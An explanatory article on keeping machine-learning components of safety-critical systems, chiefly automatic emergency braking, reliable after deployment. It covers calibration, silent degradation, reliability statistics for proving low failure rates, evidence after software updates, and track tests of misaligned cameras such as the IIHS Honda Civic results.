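# Maintenance, calibration and reliability of safety-critical machine learning systems in operation

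## What keeps a machine learning system safe after it is installed

Safety-critical systems, such as aircraft controls, radiotherapy machines and car brakes, are systems whose failure can injure or kill people. Manufacturers now build machine learning components into them, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than rules written by a programmer. The maker tests the system before selling it, but over years of use its sensors age, mechanics replace parts and the maker updates the software. Maintenance, calibration and monitoring are meant to keep the system performing as it did in testing, and reliability engineering measures how closely it still does.

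### From the windscreen to the brakes

Some cars have a camera behind the windscreen and an automatic emergency brake, which applies the brakes when a crash is imminent and the driver has not reacted. Carmakers publish little about how their production systems work, but *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg et al., 2022) describes a complete system, SMIRK, that brakes for pedestrians. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, on rural roads in clear daylight at up to 70 km/h, and its developers stress that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle.

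A radar first detects an object ahead, and a small program calculates the time to collision from the relative speeds. If that time is under four seconds (at 70 km/h, a stationary object about 78 metres away), the program passes the latest camera image to the pedestrian detector, a neural network that draws boxes around possible pedestrians and gives each a confidence score. If the detector reports a pedestrian, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training data. Hand-written rules then reject physically impossible detections, such as pedestrians in mid-air. Finally, another program combines the results and orders full braking if the confidence is above a decision threshold.

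If the chain fails, the car may either miss a pedestrian or brake hard for nothing, which engineers call ghost braking. Borg and colleagues rated missing a pedestrian as more severe but also more controllable, since the driver can still brake. The driver can do practically nothing to counter ghost braking.

Every link depends on something that can change once the car is on the road. SMIRK's training images had to use the same camera position as on the car, and its operating conditions exclude dirt on the sensors. Windscreens get dirty and crack, and workshops replace them. I-CAR (2016), a US training body for collision repairers, lists removing the windscreen among the jobs after which a forward-facing camera may need aiming again. SMIRK must place a pedestrian within 50 centimetres of the true position at distances of up to 80 metres. By simple geometry, a camera turned sideways by a little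 over a third of a degree produces a 50-centimetre error at 80 metres, which is the full allowance.

Preprocessing software alters each camera image before it reaches the network. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual operations: evening out light levels, removing sensor noise and resizing the picture. New camera software that sharpens edges a little more will change the numbers that reach the network, even if the street looks the same to a person. The network's own behaviour can also change. Engineers may develop a model with one software library and run it in the vehicle with a lighter one that stores the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) at lower precision. Paterson and colleagues warn that the model may then perform worse. A faulty memory chip can also change the network's output, and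 engineers can change it deliberately by installing retrained weights.

The threshold stays where the engineers set it, but the scores compared with it can change. The car can change too. Borg and colleagues checked their four-second limit against calculated braking distances, which hold only for a car in the condition they assumed, and worn tyres lengthen the stopping distance. Pedestrians in any real town will also be more varied than SMIRK's simulated population, which consists of men and women in casual or business clothes, boys in jeans and sweatshirts, and male road workers.

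### Maintaining a part that does not wear out

The standard vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2015) defines maintenance as all technical and management actions that keep an item able to perform as required, or restore that ability. Preventive maintenance is work to slow degradation and make failure less likely, according to *preventive maintenance* (2024) in Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary. Some of it follows a timetable, like a yearly service. Condition-based maintenance is preventive work done after an operator or an instrument has assessed the item's physical condition (Electropedia, *condition-based maintenance*, 2024). For example, a mechanic measures a brake pad and replaces it because it has grown thin. Corrective maintenance deals with equipment that has failed or is malfunctioning. The US Department of Energy's *Corrective Maintenance* describes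 it as repair or replacement that restores "the intended function or design condition".

Replacing a worn brake pad with one that meets the original specification makes the brake work again. A neural network, however, can stop working properly while still in its design condition. Ten years after installation, a technician can confirm that every digit in the file of weights is unchanged, yet the network may no longer do its job because the camera now points somewhere else, or because the streets have filled with vehicles that did not exist when the engineers collected their training images.

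Most preventive maintenance of a learned component happens outside the component. It includes cleaning the camera lens, re-aiming the camera after any work that disturbs it, and rerunning the tests on the actual hardware before deploying a new software library. Paterson and colleagues want hardware, software and integration checked at the first installation and at every later update. Corrective maintenance may be an ordinary repair, such as replacing a chip, or it may mean retraining. Retraining produces a different component from the one that passed the tests, and the new version can get wrong some cases that the old one handled correctly. Engineers call such a case a regression.

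Condition-based maintenance is the hardest of the three to apply to machine learning. A mechanic can inspect a lens, but no instrument measures how well a network still suits its surroundings. The nearest substitute is a runtime monitor, a separate check on inputs, internal states or outputs during operation that can raise an alarm or trigger a safe response. Paterson and colleagues pair this with slower, offline monitoring, in which people review whether the safety requirements still suit the place where the system is used. They mention a decision-support system for prostate cancer whose clinical use revealed a hazard missing from the original analysis. The software could classify a cancer correctly but mark too little of the tissue.

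### Three jobs called calibration

Sensor calibration means finding and correcting the difference between a sensor's readings and the true values. When a workshop calibrates a car's camera, the part that concerns the camera's position and angle relative to the car or another sensor is called extrinsic calibration. This part may no longer be accurate after the windscreen is replaced.

Calibration also has a statistical meaning. A model has good confidence calibration if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. For example, nine in ten of the boxes that a pedestrian detector scores at 0.9 should contain a pedestrian. Engineers use a set of labelled examples to adjust the scores. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a US expert committee, notes that this takes comparatively little data, but that the data should resemble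 as closely as possible the data the model will process after deployment. Scores adjusted on images from clean lenses may therefore be poorly calibrated on images from dirty ones.

Calibrating a system can also mean setting its decision threshold, which determines the balance between types of error. A lower threshold means fewer missed pedestrians but more ghost braking, where the vehicle brakes for something that isn't a pedestrian. Suppose a missed pedestrian has harm *M*, a ghost brake has harm *G*, and the model gives a well-calibrated probability *p* that the object is a pedestrian. The expected harm is *pM* if the vehicle doesn't brake and (1 − *p*)*G* if it does, so braking is better when *p* is greater than *G*/(*G* + *M*). If a miss is four times as bad as a ghost brake, the threshold should be 0.2.

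The engineers' calculation of the braking threshold works only while the model's scores match how often the objects are pedestrians. If haze on the lens leads the model to give a score of 0.15 to objects that are pedestrians 30% of the time, the car will fail to brake in some cases where it should under that calculation, although nobody has changed the threshold. Correcting the scores would fix this, but recovering the information lost to the haze requires cleaning the lens. If pedestrians and signposts now get the same score, correcting the scores cannot separate them, and any threshold low enough to catch the pedestrians will also stop the car for signposts.

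### Why degradation is often silent

Much ordinary software stops and reports an error when it receives the wrong kind of input, such as a word where it needs a date. A neural network has hardly any such checks. Its input is an array of numbers, about 6.2 million for one high-definition colour frame (1,920 by 1,080 pixels in three colours), and it turns any array of the right shape into an output by multiplying, adding and applying simple functions. A frame that is blurred, comes from a tilted camera or has a third of its area obscured by mud still has the right shape and values within the permitted range, so the network produces an output and the program raises no exception.

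The output looks normal too, because a detector that misses a pedestrian returns no bounding box, which is also the correct output for an empty road.

SMIRK checks for unfamiliar images, but only after its detector has reported a pedestrian, because the designers wanted to protect against ghost braking. A frame so blurred that the detector finds nobody never reaches the check. If the check rejects an image, the car does not brake.

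More generally, the National Academies explain that networks learn to represent only the aspects of an image that their training task required. If a new input differs from the training data in an aspect that never varied there, the network's internal representation of it may look familiar, in which case a check that relies on that representation will not flag it. A camera angle that was identical in every training image is plausibly one such aspect.

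Drivers also cannot count on a warning lamp, because it helps only with faults that the car detects. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, reports two examples from comments by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers. One car had a misaligned radar after a crash and the other had a skewed camera after a windscreen replacement, but neither gave any sign of a malfunction.

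### Reliability, and two kinds of failure

Electropedia defines *reliability* as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given interval and under given conditions. Those conditions include the environment and maintenance, so a reliability figure for an emergency brake means little unless we know who is assumed to re-aim the camera. *ISO 25010*, an international standard on software quality, defines availability as the degree to which a system is operational and accessible when someone needs it. A brake with a skewed camera can still have perfect availability, since it switches on every morning and produces output all day. The failure rate is the number of failures per unit of operation, such as a million hours or a million kilometres. Failures count towards the recorded rate only if somebody notices them, so silent degradation can make that rate lower than the true one.

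Many of the losses described so far are cases of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model receives in use and its training or test data. The National Academies trace it to training data that cover the intended conditions poorly, to training in simulation, and to changes in how common each situation is, as when a hospital that treats mostly veterans or rural patients adopts a model from a university hospital. A skewed camera also causes distribution shift, even though its surroundings have not changed.

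Reliability engineers also distinguish random hardware failures from systematic ones. A random hardware failure comes from physical wear or chance damage, as when a solder joint cracks or a memory cell flips. Nobody can predict which car will fail or when, but the failure rate across a large fleet may be steady enough to measure. A systematic failure has a fixed cause in the design, the software, the training data or a working procedure, and it recurs whenever the triggering conditions recur. A detector that misses people in yellow raincoats at dusk will tend to miss them in every car that uses the same model weights.

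Random and systematic failures need different remedies. A second computer protects against a cracked joint in the first, but two copies of one network will make the same mistake when given the same image. Replacing a part fixes a random failure but not a systematic one. The rate of a systematic failure depends on how often its trigger occurs, so a rate measured in a dry region may not apply in a wet one. Camera misalignment can be either kind. A bracket that works loose in one car is a random failure, whereas a workshop that sets up its aiming target in the wrong place will misalign every camera it services. In conventional software, engineers guard against systematic failures by checking the program against a written specification. A learned component has training examples instead of a specification, and the National Academies found the established safeguards generally incompatible with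 such components.

Testing before installation cannot settle whether a machine learning system will stay safe, because engineers cannot check some of the tests' assumptions until the system is in use. One such assumption is that their sample of unfamiliar objects resembles those the system will encounter. Other kinds of evidence are therefore needed. Reliability mathematics can show how much failure-free operation a safety claim requires, if its assumptions hold. Experiments in which researchers deliberately shift a camera or dirty an image can establish cause and effect, but only for the systems and disturbances they test. Hospital records and comparisons before and after a software update show changes in real use, but patients, staff and equipment may have changed in the same months. Insurance records cover many cars but usually contain little information about where a camera was pointing.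 Owner surveys cover only what people noticed, so they miss most silent failures. An accident investigation can reconstruct one failure closely enough to prove that it happens, but cannot show how often. Standards and laws set out what manufacturers and operators should do, but other evidence is needed to show whether doing it works.

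## What reliability mathematics can show about a learned component

When a system has run for a long time without a dangerous failure, its owners have some reason to trust it. How much depends on the length of the run, and in the simplest case they can calculate it with a few lines of algebra.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system has the same probability *p* of failing in every hour of operation, independently of what happens in other hours. Its chance of running for *n* hours without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, a tester needs a failure-free run long enough that a system failing at rate *p* would have only a 5% chance of completing it. Setting e^(−*np*) equal to 0.05 gives *np* = ln 20, or about 3, so the run must last about 3/*p* hours. For example, showing that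 the rate is below one failure per thousand hours takes about 3,000 hours without a failure. The same calculation works for miles or decisions instead of hours.

The 95% means that a system worse than *p* would pass the test at most one time in twenty. The probability that a system which has passed is good enough also depends on how likely it was to be good before the test, which this calculation leaves out.

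*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the US research organisation RAND, applies the calculation to self-driving cars. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance the cars would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that they kill no more often than human drivers do. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover it. The distance would fall to about 64 million miles at 50% confidence, which the car industry sometimes accepts for vehicle components, and rise to about 420 million at 99%.

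These figures are best cases because they apply only if nobody dies. If the cars have fatal crashes at the human rate, measuring that rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles can be enough to compare the cars' injury rate with the human rate.

A fleet in public use collects miles much faster. A million cars that each cover 10,000 miles a year will together drive about 275 million miles in ten days, but the public is then taking part in the test. With driver assistance, a clean record is also partly due to drivers who braked when the car did not. Silent degradation can also make the record look cleaner than it is.

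### Targets beyond the reach of testing

Civil aviation aims for much lower failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, discuss the best-known target, fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. By the 3/*p* rule, confirming it would take three billion flying hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even this target leaves a chance of about one in ten of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. That figure implies about 100 million flying hours, so the fleet would supply only a thirtieth of the evidence needed to confirm the target. The aviation requirement formally excluded software faults, but Littlewood and Strigini thought it unreasonable to exempt software wherever engineers quantify other risks.

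NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated that if a flight system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, a laboratory testing one copy could expect to wait 1.14 million years to see it fail. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years.

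They then examined a popular shortcut, in which engineers fix bugs as they find them and fit a curve to the falling failure rate to predict how reliable the program has become. In one program from an earlier experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 with one bug removed to less than 0.001 with six removed. If that trend continued, the program would meet the flight target once engineers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the twenty-third would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in test data from a command-and-control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so later testing has to find the faults that rarely cause failures.

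Both papers are about hand-written programs, but their arithmetic also applies to a neural network because it treats the program as a box that turns inputs into right or wrong answers. If anything, a network is harder to assess, because reviewers have no specification to check it against and so cannot add that evidence to the test results. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a bad fix can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it makes the program. Repairing a network is riskier still, because retraining can change every weight, whereas a programmer's fix may change only a few lines.

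Many learned components have easier targets than a flight control computer. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, accepts that testing can put some upper bound on the rate of unsafe failures, though not one low enough for avionics. An emergency brake is rarely needed, so engineers can state its target per demand instead of per hour. To show that it fails in fewer than one demand in 1,000, they need about 3,000 demands without a failure, which is feasible on a test track or in a simulator. Butler and Finelli calculated that 1.3 years of testing could show that a system receiving one input a day meets even their flight target, if each test took a tenth of a second. They added that slow systems usually need longer for each input, and that someone must decide whether each answer was right.

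### How long a hidden fault lasts

A system that waits for a demand can be broken for months before anyone needs it. The standard approach in industrial engineering is to divide dangerous hardware failures into those that automatic diagnostics detect and those that they miss. Diagnostic coverage is the share that the diagnostics detect, weighted by how often each failure occurs. The missed failures occur at a rate written λ_DU, for "dangerous undetected", and engineers look for them with a periodic test called a proof test.

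Suppose technicians carry out a perfect proof test every *T* hours and repair whatever they find. At a time *t* after a test, the probability that a hidden fault is already present is about λ_DU × *t*. This climbs in a straight line from zero to λ_DU × *T* and then drops back to zero at the next test, so its average is half the peak:

PFDavg ≈ λ_DU × *T* / 2

PFDavg is the average probability of failure on demand. The formula leaves out the usually short time during which detected faults wait for repair.

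A device with 2 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour averages one about every 57 years. If it is proof-tested every year (8,760 hours) and has 90% diagnostic coverage, its rate of undetected dangerous failures (λ_DU) is 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour and its average probability of failure on demand is about 8.8 × 10⁻⁴, or one demand in 1,140. With 60% coverage, λ_DU is 8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour and the probability is about 3.5 × 10⁻³, or one demand in 285. The operator would then have to test every three months to bring the probability back down to 8.8 × 10⁻⁴.

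The same reasoning applies to inspecting a car's sensors. The misaligned radar and the skewed camera that American insurers reported to NHTSA produced no warning, so diagnostic coverage of those two faults was effectively zero. Suppose that each year one camera in 100 becomes misaligned without the car detecting it. If inspections check the camera's aim every two years, about 1% of cars will have a misaligned camera at any given time. Yearly inspections would reduce that to 0.5%. But cameras often lose their aim at a known moment, such as a windscreen replacement. If four in five misalignments happen in workshops, and the workshops check the aim before returning the car, then inspections every two years leave only 0.2% of cars misaligned. On these assumed numbers, checking the aim after every relevant repair reduces misalignment more than inspecting cars twice as often.

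The inspection also has to be able to find the fault. A technician who only checks that the camera switches on and delivers a picture will pass a skewed camera. If the yearly proof test of the device with 90% diagnostic coverage reveals nine in ten of the hidden faults, the remaining tenth can build up over the device's whole life. Over 15 years, the average probability of failure becomes about 2.1 × 10⁻³, more than twice the figure for a perfect test. Testing every month instead of every year would only reduce it to about 1.4 × 10⁻³, because most of the risk comes from faults the test cannot reveal.

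### Faults that inspection schedules miss

The proof-test formula describes a part that works when new and breaks at some random later time. A learned component's own errors are instead systematic. The detector that misses people in yellow raincoats at dusk had that weakness when it left the factory. The weakness did not begin at a random time between tests, so the formula's term for half the test interval has no meaning here. The probability of failure from this weakness is the share of demands that involve a person in a yellow raincoat at dusk, multiplied by how often the detector misses such a person. This probability is the same before and after an inspection.

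The rate can also change over time. It rises in November, when dusk falls during the drive home, and a software update can raise it overnight across the whole fleet.

Clustered errors also reduce the benefit of redundancy. Suppose a car has two sensor systems that each fail in one demand in 1,000. If they fail independently, both will fail in one demand in a million. If just 5% of each system's failures have a cause that disables both, such as dense fog or the same gap in the training data, both will fail in at least one demand in 20,000, which is fifty times as often. Butler and Finelli raised this objection to running several separately written programs and letting them vote. Claims of extreme reliability for such designs depend on the programs failing independently, and no experiment can establish that independence at such low failure rates.

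The 3/*p* rule has the same weakness. If a thousand cars running the same software drive a total of three million miles in a dry summer, they provide a great deal of evidence about how the software performs on dry roads and hardly any about rain.

### Counting each condition as often as it occurs

Engineers can partly correct for this with an operational profile, a description of how often each kind of input occurs in use. If inputs of kind *i* make up a share *w*ᵢ of the total and the system fails on a fraction *p*ᵢ of them, the overall probability of failure is the sum of *w*ᵢ × *p*ᵢ over all kinds.

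Suppose an emergency brake fails in one demand in 10,000 on dry roads, one in 1,000 in daytime rain and one in 20 in rain at night. In a dry region, where these conditions make up 90%, 9% and 1% of demands, it fails in about seven demands in 10,000 overall. In a wetter region, where the shares are 70%, 25% and 5%, the same brake fails in about 28 in 10,000, four times as often. Littlewood and Strigini warned that tests can predict a program's reliability only if the test cases statistically resemble the inputs in use.

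A profile also makes testing more efficient. Showing that the brake fails in fewer than one in 100 demands in night rain takes about 300 demands in those conditions without a failure. A test team can stage these with sprinklers and a dummy, whereas collecting them from the dry region's traffic would take 30,000 demands of all kinds.

The method needs the frequency of each condition, taken from traffic, weather or fleet records, and the probability of failure in each condition, taken from tests with known correct answers. Those answers can be hard to get. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that either lets a self-driving car carry out its plan or intervenes. If the monitor lets the plan go ahead, later events usually show whether that was right. If it brakes and nothing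 happens, nobody knows whether the braking was necessary, and analysts have to simulate what the car and other road users would otherwise have done. The paper describes logs that record each decision with the software version and a narrowly defined set of conditions (for example, a dry urban street by day, a junction with traffic lights, and a speed of 10 to 15 metres per second).

Someone also has to choose the conditions that divide the profile. A profile divided only by weather and light averages people in yellow raincoats with everyone else at dusk. If the component fails more often on people in yellow raincoats, and the raincoats become more common, the true failure rate will rise but the calculated one will not change.

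### Starting from what an assessor can defend

Bayesian inference lets an assessor include what engineers knew before the test, which the 3/*p* rule and an operational profile leave out. The assessor first states how probable each possible failure rate is (the prior), then updates those probabilities with the test results. This gives the probability that the failure rate is below the limit, which a regulator would probably like to have. However, when a test produces few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the shape of the prior, and hardly anyone can justify a complete prior for a new kind of car.

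In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues (2020) propose a way round this for self-driving cars, using conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the few beliefs that the evidence supports, then uses a theorem to find, among all the priors that fit those beliefs, the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

The method needs an engineering goal ε for the failure rate, the assessor's confidence θ that the car already meets the goal before road testing, and a floor below which no car's failure rate can go. Zhao and colleagues set the floor at 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile, since a tyre can burst however good the software is. The other inputs are the miles driven, the failures seen and the limit *p* that the assessor wants to show. If there were no failures, the least favourable prior puts probability θ exactly at the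 goal and the rest just above *p*. In other words, if the car missed its goal, it missed by just enough to be unacceptable, because such a car is the hardest to tell from a good one. For 95% confidence the required distance works out as

*n* ≈ ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (*p* − ε)

Zhao and colleagues kept RAND's limit, which is the human death rate, and added a goal of one-hundredth of that rate. An assessor who is 90% confident beforehand that the car meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a death to show that it is within the limit, a quarter of RAND's 275 million. An assessor who is only 10% confident needs 476 million.

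The method therefore saves about 200 million miles of driving, all because of the 90% confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence could come from simulation, from the record of similar systems, or from a backup safety system simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional means. It would be hard to justify for a neural network with no such backup. The result is conservative only relative to the stated beliefs, so if the 90% is too optimistic, the conclusion will be too. The method's advantage is that it states the 90% explicitly, where others can challenge it. However, no amount of failure-free driving will support a claim stricter than the engineering goal.

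Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show that a seemingly neutral prior can contain strong assumptions. They wanted a 99% probability that a program would handle its next 46 demands correctly. Under a uniform prior, where every failure probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely, 4,602 successful demands are enough. When they kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to three broad ranges, and assumed the least favourable distribution within each range, the requirement rose to 46,861 demands. With one failure, the totals were 9,229 and 52,320 respectively.

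Like SMIRK, the safety monitor in the 2026 paper can make two kinds of error, missing a danger or intervening unnecessarily. Salako and Muhammad asked how many further correct decisions would restore an assessor's confidence after a single error. Whether the log distinguishes the two kinds matters only once an error has occurred. In one case, where the error followed about 900 billion correct decisions, an assessor who knew its type needed about 10 trillion more, roughly a thousand times as many as an assessor whose log recorded only "failure".

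An assessor who knows which of the two errors occurred is more pessimistic because a good monitor might almost never make one of them, so seeing that error is strong evidence that the monitor is not good. If the assessor's beliefs allow that a good monitor never makes that error, no amount of later success can restore confidence. An assessor whose log does not distinguish the two errors may therefore use a conservative method in good faith and still reach a dangerously optimistic answer. Fleet operators should record whether the car missed something or braked for nothing.

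Most of these calculations still treat each decision as independent of the last. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, by Salako and Zhao (2022), drops that assumption, and the 2025 paper reports that even small departures from independence can change the results significantly. The 2026 paper gives an example in which the outcome of one decision affects the odds for the next. Confidence grows with every correct decision if the assessor fully trusts independence, but if there is any doubt, the guaranteed confidence grows for a while and then falls towards zero. A very long run of correct decisions could come from a good system or from a poor one in easy conditions, and more driving in the same conditions would not show which.

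### What an update does to the record

The evidence described so far applies to only one fixed version of the system. Salako and Muhammad limit their results to the period between significant updates, and they count retraining and a changed decision threshold as significant. The strictest policy is to discard the old evidence after each update and start again. A manufacturer that updated its cars every month and wanted to meet RAND's figure for each version would need about 330,000 cars on the road, each driving 10,000 miles a year. It would finish collecting the evidence just as the next update replaced that version. The opposite policy is to keep all the old evidence, which assumes that the update did no harm.

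Zhao and colleagues worked out an intermediate position. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, exactly enough to show with 95% confidence that it is as safe as human drivers. The further miles that the new version needs depend on the assessor's confidence that it is no worse than the old one:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
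|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

If there is a one-in-a-hundred chance that the new version is worse than the old one, it needs 19 million miles. The 170 million miles in the last row is far more than the old version needed when it had no record at all, because the old version started with 90% confidence that it met a very strict goal. In this calculation the new version has no such confidence of its own, only an 80% chance of being at least as good as the old one. If engineers have separate grounds for trusting the new version, they should add them to the calculation.

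Past a certain point, a longer record for the old version makes matters worse. The better the old version looks, the more of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the update degraded an excellent system. Only driving the new version can reduce that risk.

The outcome therefore depends on whether anyone can justify 99% rather than 80%. For a small correction to handwritten code, a reviewer can at least trace what the change affects. After retraining, engineers can rerun the old tests, but the new network may have regressed on cases the tests do not contain, so measured comparisons of the old and new versions are especially important. An update made in response to a failure needs extra caution. Salako and Muhammad cite a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more conservative to assume the fix changed nothing, and keep the failure and the earlier successes in the count,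 than to delete the failure and start a new count.

The same mathematics covers an unchanged car in a changed environment. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a self-driving car that has spent the winter in a city and will now drive there in summer. They describe each season as an operational profile, in which difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, and take this as grounds for 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. In their example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios count for about as much as 120 summer ones. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, adding 1,000 winter ones raises confidence from 84% to 90% that the car fails in fewer than one scenario in 1,000, and beyond that the gain levels off. The argument holds only if the list of difficult scenarios includes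 those in which this particular network fails. A detector that copes with rain but not with low sun could do worse in summer. The paper leaves software updates to later work.

Some evidence survives an update because it never concerned the part that changed. Failure rates for a camera bracket or a memory chip still hold after retraining if the hardware and its use are the same. The operational profile also still holds, because it describes the roads. Developers need good records to identify which evidence survives. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014) starts from the safety case, the document in which developers set out their safety claims and the evidence for each. After a change, they have to work out which evidence still describes the current system and which reflects an old design or an old assumption about its use. Schäbe and Braband (2015),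 in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, quote a recommendation of a million operating hours and detailed documentation of even minor changes for the two highest safety levels in the industrial standard IEC 61508. By the 3/*p* rule, a million hours without failure support a rate of only about three per million hours, so developers would need a good deal of other evidence as well.

Changing a learned component can invalidate some of the reliability evidence for other parts of the system, even those that haven't changed. Suppose a simple backup system has caught 99% of the old network's dangerous errors. Zhao and colleagues point out that when the network changes, so do the failures that the backup has to handle. The new network may make fewer errors, but if they occur in different situations, the 99% figure no longer applies.

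## Track and dataset tests of misaligned sensors

Frequent inspections are justified only if a misaligned sensor is dangerous. The danger depends on the size and direction of the error and on how the car's software uses the sensor's data. Engineers can make a first estimate from geometry, and they have tested such estimates by rotating cameras out of alignment in track tests and by rotating recorded sensor data in software.

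### How a small angle becomes a large error

A camera can turn left or right (yaw), tilt up or down (pitch) or rotate about its line of sight (roll). A yaw error of angle *e* shifts the apparent position of an object at distance *d* sideways by *d* × tan *e*. If the error is 0.6°, the shift is about 0.52 metres for an object 50 metres ahead and about a metre for one 100 metres ahead. That can be enough for the software to place a stopped car in the next lane, or a parked car in the vehicle's path. If the camera slides two centimetres sideways without turning, the shift is only two centimetres at every distance.

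Pitch errors can matter more, because software with only one camera may calculate distance by assuming the road is flat. If the camera is at height *h* and looks down at an angle θ to the point where an object meets the road, the distance is *h*/tan θ. From a camera 1.4 metres up, an object 50 metres away is 1.6° below the horizontal. If the camera has tilted by 0.6° and the software does not correct for it, the measured angle becomes 1.0° or 2.2°, depending on the direction of the tilt, and the calculated distance becomes about 80 or 36 metres. The first error would delay braking and the second would bring it forward. At 20 metres the same tilt gives 24 or 17 metres, so the error shrinks as the car gets closer.

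Many cars also have a radar, which measures distance directly, so these figures cannot predict what a particular model will do.

### The Honda Civic tests

The best-known track results come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which found the problem by accident. Its staff were comparing carmakers' own windscreens with cheaper aftermarket ones when one of them, driving a 2016 Honda Civic, noticed that its lane-departure warning was badly wrong. The camera bracket on the aftermarket windscreen was out of place, by one degree according to Davey (2017), in *Tech Talk*. The testers then deliberately turned a camera 0.4° to the left and 0.6° to the right. They drove the car at an obstacle at 25 mph (40 km/h) and measured how far the system misplaced the lane lines. The trade journalist John Huetter published the figures, with explanations from Sean O'Malley, the institute's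 senior test coordinator:

| Camera | Warning | Automatic braking begins | Speed at impact | Largest lane-line error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 38 m away (3.4 s) | 16 m away (1.5 s) | none reported | none reported |
| 0.4° to the left | 37 m (3.3 s) | 16 m (1.5 s) | none reported | 38 cm |
| Misplaced bracket | 34 m (3.0 s) | 14 m (1.3 s) | 5 mph (8 km/h) | 53 cm |
| 0.6° to the right | 31 m (2.8 s) | 10 m (0.9 s) | 20 mph (32 km/h) | 69 cm |

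At 20 mph the car still had 64% of the kinetic energy it had at 25 mph. Late braking only partly explains why it was still moving that fast. If the car had slowed as sharply as it did with the misplaced bracket, it would have hit the obstacle at about 14 mph. So it must also have braked more gently on average, perhaps because brake pressure takes time to build or because the software commanded only partial braking at first.

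The size of the angle is a poor predictor of the damage. The bracket that was 1° out did less harm than the camera turned by 0.6°, probably because the direction of the error matters or because results vary from run to run. Davey mentions numerous tests, but neither account gives the number of runs behind each figure. The difference between 38 and 37 metres could easily be chance, but an impact at 20 mph is harder to explain as chance.

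All the bad results came before recalibration. IIHS later had two of the cameras calibrated successfully, the one on the misplaced bracket and the one turned to the left. Nobody ever calibrated the camera in its worst position, 0.6° to the right. A dealer tried and reported that it was impossible, but O'Malley found that the staff had skipped steps, including parking the car on a level surface and measuring the distances to the calibration target properly. O'Malley expected that the correct procedure would have worked, but did not take the car back. Huetter reports no braking runs after calibration, so the evidence that calibration would have restored the braking is O'Malley's judgement and not a measurement. The story has since changed in retelling. FenderBender's *ADAS calibrations*, for example, attributes the braking failure to a technician who had calibrated the car badly. (ADAS stands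 for advanced driver assistance systems.)

The Civic was also an exception, so the widely quoted figures describe the worst case the institute found. Safelite's *IIHS Advisory*, a summary by a windscreen replacement company, says the institute tested eight vehicles and found negligible differences between types of glass in all but the Civic. Steinken's *IIHS Research Shows Risk of Uncalibrated ADAS Tech* (2018) reports that O'Malley had seen no similar problem with 12 other windscreens. Huetter adds that the team generally noticed no braking problems with calibrated or uncalibrated cameras.

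Misalignment can also cause unnecessary braking. FenderBender's *Issues Persist with Uncalibrated ADAS Systems* (2019) relates O'Malley's account of a Toyota Prius whose radar was tilted 2° upwards after a crash repair. The car braked when it approached bridges. The insurer had paid $700 for a calibration that the workshop never did. In O'Malley's experience, a system had to be "really far off" before the car reported a fault.

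Calibration can itself misalign a sensor. Scott Kaboos, who worked on collision repair training at Honda, described a demonstration in which staff calibrated a car on an uneven floor. The car then drove into a test target at 20 mph without braking, beeping or showing a warning light, according to Autobody News' *Automakers*. *Why Calibration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) Technology is Mandatory*, by the repair chain Caliber, gives the slope of the floor as 1.5°. This was a training demonstration, not a controlled experiment, but it illustrates why a completed calibration is weak evidence that a sensor is aimed correctly.

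### Larger angles, smaller effects

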